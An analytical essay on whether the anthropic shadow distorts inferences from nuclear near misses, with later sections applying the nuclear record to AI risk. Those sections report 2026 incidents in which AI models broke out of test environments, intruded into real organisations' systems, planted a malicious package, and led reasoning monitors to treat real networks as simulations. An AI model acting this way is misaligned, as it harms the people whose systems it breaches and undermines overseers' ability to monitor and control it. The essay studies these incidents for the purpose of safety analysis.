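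Jack knows how deadly each eruption is, so once he has counted the eruptions, the fact that none was fatal adds nothing. With nuclear near misses, the escalation probability *e* is unknown, and it is the main thing people want to estimate. The cancellation above therefore doesn't apply directly, but the comparison with the Martian does. If Jill watched ten independent incidents end peacefully, she would lower her estimate of *e* by the same calculation that answered Galef's puzzle. People on Earth have the same evidence, so they should lower their estimates too.

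Thomas makes a similar point about a 2019 estimate of humanity's natural extinction rate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, where the fatal rate itself is unknown. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, which supports a rate of one extinction per 100 million years a million times more strongly than a rate of 7 in 100,000 per year. The three researchers worried that these figures might mislead, because a species may need a long safe period before it can study its own past. Thomas answers that humanity's survival through that period is also evidence, and that including it cancels the correction for this effect.

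The 2010 paper contains a version of this result. When Ćirković and colleagues consider a series of disasters whose frequency and deadliness are both unknown, they use the same likelihood and uniform priors as the two-parameter calculation for *r* and *e*. They observe that the more disasters people have survived, the less deadly disasters can be, so survivors in that model can learn from their survival as they would from any other evidence.

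### Where a shadow remains

Thomas admits that one step in his argument is contentious. Extinction changes how many people ever live, and some theories hold that this number affects what each person should believe. Two rules dominate the debate over whether it does.

Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in their *reference class*, the set of observers they might have been. SSA doesn't specify which observers belong to that class. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), a person's existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

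If there is only one Earth, the rules agree about the Cold War example. Suppose a billion people live before the crisis and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. In a world that survives, half of all people live after the crisis. With everyone in the reference class, SSA therefore multiplies both the 1% and 90% chances of survival by one half, and the odds stay at 90 to 1. SIA first gives surviving worlds double weight because they contain twice as many people, but this doubles both figures, so the odds are still 90 to 1.

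The rules can disagree if there are many Earths, which might be the case because the universe is vast or because the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right and every possible outcome happens in some branch. Suppose 100 Earths face the same risk. If the risk is 99%, one Earth survives, and about 1% of all the people who ever live do so after the crisis. If the risk is 10%, 90 Earths survive, and the share is 47%. If the reference class includes everyone who ever lives, a person who finds that the crisis is over should therefore still strongly favour the lower risk. But if it includes only people living after the crisis, everyone in it finds that the crisis is over, whatever the risk was. Survival is then no evidence about the risk, and the anthropic shadow applies in full.

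| Assumptions | Odds for the 10% risk | Expected risk of another such crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One Earth, SSA or SIA | 90 to 1 | 11.0% |
| 100 Earths, SIA | 90 to 1 | 11.0% |
| 100 Earths, SSA, class of everyone who ever lives | 48 to 1 | 11.8% |
| 100 Earths, SSA, class of people living after the crisis | 1 to 1 | 54.5% |

Lukas Finnveden worked out a less extreme case in a comment on *How good is humanity at coordination?* (Buck, 2020). He assumes even odds that humans are relatively competent at handling nuclear weapons. If they are, there is a 70% chance that everyone survives, a 20% chance that only 5% do, and a 10% chance that nobody does. If they aren't, the chances are 10%, 20% and 70%. He also assumes that there are many Earths and that the reference class is everyone alive in the current year. Almost everyone in that class sees a peaceful world either way, 98.6% if humans are competent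 and 90.9% if not. Under SSA, seeing peace therefore raises the probability of competence from 50% only to 52%. Under SIA it rises to 87.5%, the same result as an ordinary update that ignores observer selection. Finnveden chose the numbers for illustration and thinks extinction is much less likely than they imply.

*Nuclear Fine-Tuning* (2022), an essay by a philosophy undergraduate, uses the same effect to argue that most Earths may already have had a nuclear war. If half of them had a war that killed 95% of their population, about 95% of people living in the 2020s would still have no such war in their past. The author compares this with a common explanation of why the laws of physics suit life: there are many universes, and living things can only find themselves in a suitable one. The author argues that anyone who accepts that explanation should accept that the peace since 1945 might have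 a similar one.

This argument depends on counting only people alive now, a choice that is hard to justify. The essay considers the objection that one might have lived at another time, but replies that this makes little difference. If 95% of Earths had suffered a war, they would average 0.78 billion people each in 2020, not far below the billion alive in 1820, so living in the 2020s would be no great surprise. But the relevant comparison is with the hypothesis that there were no wars. If we count everyone who has ever lived, finding oneself in a peaceful 2020s is nearly 20 times more probable on that hypothesis, which removes most of the anthropic shadow.

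Finnveden is sceptical for the same reason. He sees no reason to limit the reference class to people who survive a nuclear war. Adding all past humans brings SSA close to SIA, and adding enough observers whom a nuclear war couldn't affect, such as aliens, makes the two practically identical. Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the shadow paper, proposed in his book *Anthropic Bias* that a respectable conclusion of this kind shouldn't depend much on the reference class. *Against Anthropic Shadow* applies this test to the shadow, which fails it.

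A class that always consists of people alive now would also prevent anyone from ever learning that a deadly risk is small. After 1,000 crises, any one of which could have killed everyone, the survivors would have to be as worried as after the first. This seems to me a good reason to reject the class. But SSA with a wider class and SIA also have strange consequences. SSA with a wider class implies that humanity is more likely to end soon, because people living today would then be less unusually early. SIA favours hypotheses merely because they imply enormous populations. Philosophers have not settled on a rule, so some small probability that the shadow is real seems appropriate.

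### Wars that leave survivors

Even under the most favorable assumptions, the anthropic shadow is large only if a catastrophe leaves almost no survivors. Jeff Kaufman pointed out in *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013) that a war between the United States and the Soviet Union would have killed billions but left many people alive. Peaceful worlds are then over-represented among observers only by the ratio of their population to that of war-torn worlds. If a war would have halved the number of people alive today, a randomly chosen person is twice as likely to come from any given peaceful Earth as from any given war-torn one, which is a modest bias.

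In Finnveden's example, the selection effect shrinks quickly as the fraction of people who survive a nuclear war rises. With his many Earths and narrow reference class unchanged, seeing peace raises the probability of competence from 50% to 59% if every nuclear war leaves 5% of people alive. If every war leaves half alive, the probability rises to 82%, close to the 87.5% found by ignoring selection. In another comment on *How good is humanity at coordination?*, Finnveden reported that Anders Sandberg, who also co-wrote the shadow paper, had said in a podcast that selection changes the estimated risk of nuclear war by less than a factor of two. Sandberg's argument used statistics on near misses, and Finnveden didn't think anyone had written it up. A factor of two would be small compared with the disagreements among published estimates.

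A commenter on *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* argued that only people who can think about selection effects should count, and that a war would hit the cities with universities hardest. The number of scientists might fall tenfold while the rest of the population only halved. Survivors who were busy finding food would also have little time to think about probability. Counting only these people strengthens the shadow somewhat. If a tenth of them were left, Finnveden's figure would be 65% instead of 82%. But this narrows the reference class again, to people who happen to be asking this question. The essay's author, who believes in the shadow, doubted that only such people count.

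In the discussion of Buck's post, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested a stranger reason why few observers might see a world ruined by nuclear war, even if such wars were common in reality. Most people who seem to live in this era might be in computer simulations run by later civilisations, and those civilisations might rarely simulate ruined worlds. He doubted that this should change anyone's behaviour, because what people do matters most if they are not in a simulation, and most unsimulated people who see a peaceful history live in worlds where nuclear war is rare. He tentatively concluded that people should act as if nuclear war is rare.

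Selection also can't explain why there have been no small nuclear wars. Rohin Shah observed in the same discussion that no man-made disaster has ever killed even 10% of humanity, and that a disaster of that size would barely reduce the number of people left to observe it. If a nuclear torpedo had sunk one American destroyer in October 1962 and led to nothing more, almost everyone would have survived.

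## Applying the nuclear record to artificial intelligence

People use the nuclear record to argue about how well humanity handles dangerous technology, why a person should be able to overrule a machine, and what organisations gain by reporting near misses. The record supports some of these arguments much better than others.

### Competence or luck

In 2020 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, described two camps among people who work on threats to humanity's survival. His own camp looks at the near misses and projects like the Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating even if the leadership was dead, and concludes that humans probably can't handle extremely dangerous technology. The other camp looks at the absence of nuclear war since 1945 and concludes that they can. He said people in his camp tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 40–80%, and people in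 the other at 1–10%.

Those figures were one person's impression of his colleagues in 2020. More recent worries rest mostly on evidence about AI itself. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that recent incidents and faster progress had led some researchers and industry leaders to want AI development to slow down soon, because they fear humanity will lose control of AI.

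Shlegeris admitted that in 1945 he would have lost a bet on whether anyone would use nuclear weapons in the next fifty years. He might have given "no use" a 30% chance. But he thought he would have won most bets about recklessness, such as whether somebody would build a doomsday machine. He might have given reckless acts like that 30%, and the optimists 5%. If we suppose that the optimists gave "no use" 90%, and treat the two bets as independent, we can score both camps, along with a view that neither holds:

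| View | Doomsday machine | No nuclear use | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are careful | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| People are reckless and nothing else protects them | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| People are reckless but something else prevents disaster | 30% | 90% | 27% |

The last view fits best, and it resembles Rohin Shah's reply to Shlegeris. Shah argued that the lack of really bad failures implies some filter that makes them unlikely, even if nobody knows what it is. He said he would think the filter much weaker if COVID turned out to have come from a biosecurity failure. He also guessed that he might put the risk from AI at about 30% if he came to attribute the lack of such failures to luck, so much of his disagreement with Shlegeris was about history.

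The filter hypothesis fits the nuclear record well partly because an unknown protector can explain any run of good outcomes. To apply the hypothesis to AI, one has to say what the filter is. One candidate is fear. Kennedy and Khrushchev could both picture a nuclear war, and neither stood to gain from one. AI developers gain from building more capable systems and disagree about whether those systems are dangerous, so fear should restrain them less. Another candidate is the difficulty of making bomb material, which has kept nuclear weapons in the hands of a few states. Trained AI models lack this protection because anyone who obtains one can easily copy it.

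A more hopeful possibility is that small failures usually come first and people learn from them. Drollette's *Introduction* gives the example of the ozone layer, where scientists noticed the damage and governments banned the chemicals responsible before the hole could spread over the whole planet. This could work for AI too, but only if its early failures are visible and resemble the later ones. Shah's argument is a reason for some optimism about AI, but a weak one until somebody shows that the same filter applies to it.

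The United States had no independent nuclear regulator until 1975, nine years after a reactor near Detroit partly melted. Before then, one agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy piece from May 2026, wrongly argues that the country didn't wait for a meltdown before creating an independent regulator.

### A person who can overrule the machine

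People often cite Petrov's decision to distrust the satellite warning as a reason to keep humans in control of AI. His decision shows that a person can catch a machine's error, but one case is too little to tell how often people do. Starting from a uniform prior on the catch rate, one success in one attempt gives a posterior mean of two thirds, with a 95% credible interval from 16% to 99%.

The less famous American warning conferences are better evidence. Between 1977 and 1983, officers dismissed nearly all doubtful sensor signals at the first conference and called only six threat assessment conferences, none of which led to a launch. People working with several sensors and an established procedure were evidently good at dismissing routine alarms. There was no crisis like the Cuban missile crisis in those years, so the record is weaker evidence of how they would have done under that kind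 of pressure.

Petrov could contribute to the decision because he knew things that the computer didn't take into account. Drollette describes the opposite situation in the 2017 California wildfires, when navigation apps sent drivers towards the fire because the roads there were empty. Drivers had a good reason to ignore the app only if they could see something beyond the screen, such as smoke.

Anyone who supervises an AI system mainly by reading its own explanations has little else to check them against. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported a test of automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The monitors would have missed the most worrying incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat a real computer network as a simulation. A person with no other source of information could make the same mistake.

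Human control of AI is now a subject of diplomacy between the United States and China. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control".

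Neither formula would necessarily preserve a job like Petrov's, which involves assessing warnings but not deciding whether to launch. A government could automate that job, leave the final decision to a president who has only a few minutes to make it, and still claim that a human was involved. And on submarine B-59, the danger came from a person, the captain, whom another officer may have had to calm down. The nuclear record therefore supports a more specific safeguard than "a human in the loop", namely several people with independent information, enough time, and permission to doubt the machine.

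### Reporting incidents

Aviation is the usual model for learning from near misses. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if people report them promptly. Nuclear organisations often discouraged such reporting. Petrov recalled being reprimanded over his paperwork, and the Soviet submariners kept quiet for decades.

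AI companies disclose more than the Cold War militaries did, but they mostly choose what to disclose. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The review found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to look for similar incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious.

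The number of known incidents at Anthropic rose from zero to four within weeks because people looked for them. As with nuclear accidents, a longer list can result from better reporting rather than a higher incident rate.

Companies also interpret the incidents they report. In July Anthropic called its own incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' instructions described a simulation and a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. By September it had concluded that the models were reasoning in a biased way, dismissing good evidence that their targets were real, and that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that the company had also blamed the misconfiguration in a letter to Congress, which it later walked back. Anthropic's chief executive,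 Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled this better.

Outside investigators can correct for such motives if they can see and publish the evidence. Anthropic has given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wide access to investigate the four incidents. METR also studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but outsiders must then rely on METR's judgement. Cotra thinks the evidence itself should be public, because nobody has a settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI.

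### When an AI incident is a near miss

A useful way to tell a near miss for catastrophe from a minor accident is to list the steps still missing and ask how likely each one was. In Petrov's case the missing steps were decisions. The missiles were ready and no new technology was needed, so leaders could have destroyed much of the world within hours if they had believed the warning. Specialists disagree about how likely that was.

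Anthropic's incidents were much further from catastrophe. In the worst, the model Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package into a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Each incident involved a single copy of a model trying to finish its assigned exercise, and the company found no coordination with other copies and no attempt to hide evidence. These were serious intrusions but not near misses for a global catastrophe. They would have been if the models had been able to cause mass deaths or resist being shut down, and only something fragile had stopped them.

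They are better evidence about how models behave when a safeguard fails. The UK government's AI Security Institute separately tested Mythos 5 with its internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. Historians can't calculate a rate like this for Petrov, because they can't rerun the situation he faced.

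Researchers can also rerun an AI incident from partway through. One of Anthropic's internal models stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from different points in the same episode, it continued the attack in most reruns, so the original stop may have been luck rather than good judgement. Sagan and Tertrais disagree about whether luck or good judgement kept nuclear near misses from becoming disasters, but they cannot rerun those incidents to find out.

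Replays are also an imperfect guide to how models would behave in the real world. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. In a wider set of such tests, two newer models misbehaved about 30% of the time, but they acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that the setting was simulated. Anthropic is therefore right to be cautious about treating the 30% as a forecast of their real-world behavior.

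### Where the comparison breaks down

Almost all the known nuclear near misses involved two governments, each with a strong central command. AI has more developers, and one developer's safety record may be weak evidence about the others. If each of two developers had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year would be 2%, compared with 39% if there were fifty developers.

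Although AI can act fast, each run in the 2026 incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, longer than Petrov or the crew of B-59 had to decide. Nobody was watching closely enough to use that time, and in the January case people took about seven months to notice.

Failures of AI can also stay hidden, while nobody can overlook a nuclear war. We know that there has been none since 1945, so the only doubt is about what this means. With AI, a record of no failures may itself be wrong. According to a cybersecurity blogger's summary of Anthropic's latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it hadn't noticed earlier, in a classifier, an automated filter meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

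The most important difference is that AI systems keep becoming more capable, so a safety record can be out of date within months. The nuclear risk changes too, as governments build faster missiles or quarrel over new territory, but a warhead from 1962 could already destroy a city. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

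### A safe record with weaker systems

In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through *misalignment*, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

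A safety record is informative only about dangers that could have shown up in it. One hypothesis is that advanced AI will be safe, and another is that it will cause a catastrophe as soon as it is able to. If no system has been able to so far, both hypotheses predict a history without catastrophes, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the clean record doesn't change the odds between them.

The years without an AI catastrophe are weak evidence about the safety of future AI because AI was too weak to cause one. This is not an effect of anthropic shadow, since Thomas's Martian, who would have survived any disaster on Earth, would learn just as little from those years. Nuclear weapons have been able to kill enormous numbers of people for decades, so each year without nuclear war has tested the precautions against the real danger. The nuclear record is therefore more reassuring about nuclear weapons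 than the AI record is about future AI.

Weaker systems can still provide useful warnings about the kinds of failure to expect from stronger ones. Anthropic had seen milder versions of the same biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models, and it considers the 2026 incidents more severe cases of known problems. Yet its tests before release did not show that the behaviour could be this severe.

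Arguments for the safety of current models draw on experience with older ones. In its review of a sabotage-risk report about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, METR (2025) relied on the model's limited capabilities and on experience with previous models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also counts experience with earlier models as evidence against hidden misalignment, but lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he thought most current models were pretty well aligned but was very worried about future ones. He thought there was still little evidence to rule out that aligning AI will be as hard as the Apollo programme was.

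The argument from limited capabilities also becomes less reliable as AI systems improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that such capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Developers may therefore struggle to tell when their models become capable of causing a catastrophe.

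### Claims about a future shadow

Some writers bring the anthropic shadow into the debate about AI. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* uses it to argue that the failure of past doomsday predictions is no reason to dismiss new ones, because people can only ever observe the predictions that fail. A commenter raises much the same objection as Thomas. A better reason for the essay's conclusion is that failed prophecies about gods or comets are very weak evidence about AI.

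akarlin (2025), in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, extends the idea to the future. The essay assumes that most moments of experience belong to worlds that survive, because those worlds remember or simulate their past, and that we should expect to be in one of them. If advanced AI is close and usually fatal, something will probably delay it first. The essay suggests a war over Taiwan, where manufacturers make most of the world's advanced chips, or an AI-assisted biological attack that leads to a global taboo, by the early 2030s.

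One commenter compares this to believing that God protects civilisation. Another accepts the premise for the sake of argument but points out that a five-year delay would add too few observers to matter, and that it would have to last about 1,000 years, with civilisation at roughly today's level.

The argument also assumes that humanity will survive, when the probability of survival is what needs to be estimated. Even if we knew that humanity would survive, a timely war would be only one possible explanation. Advanced AI might be less dangerous than akarlin thinks, or people might make it safe.
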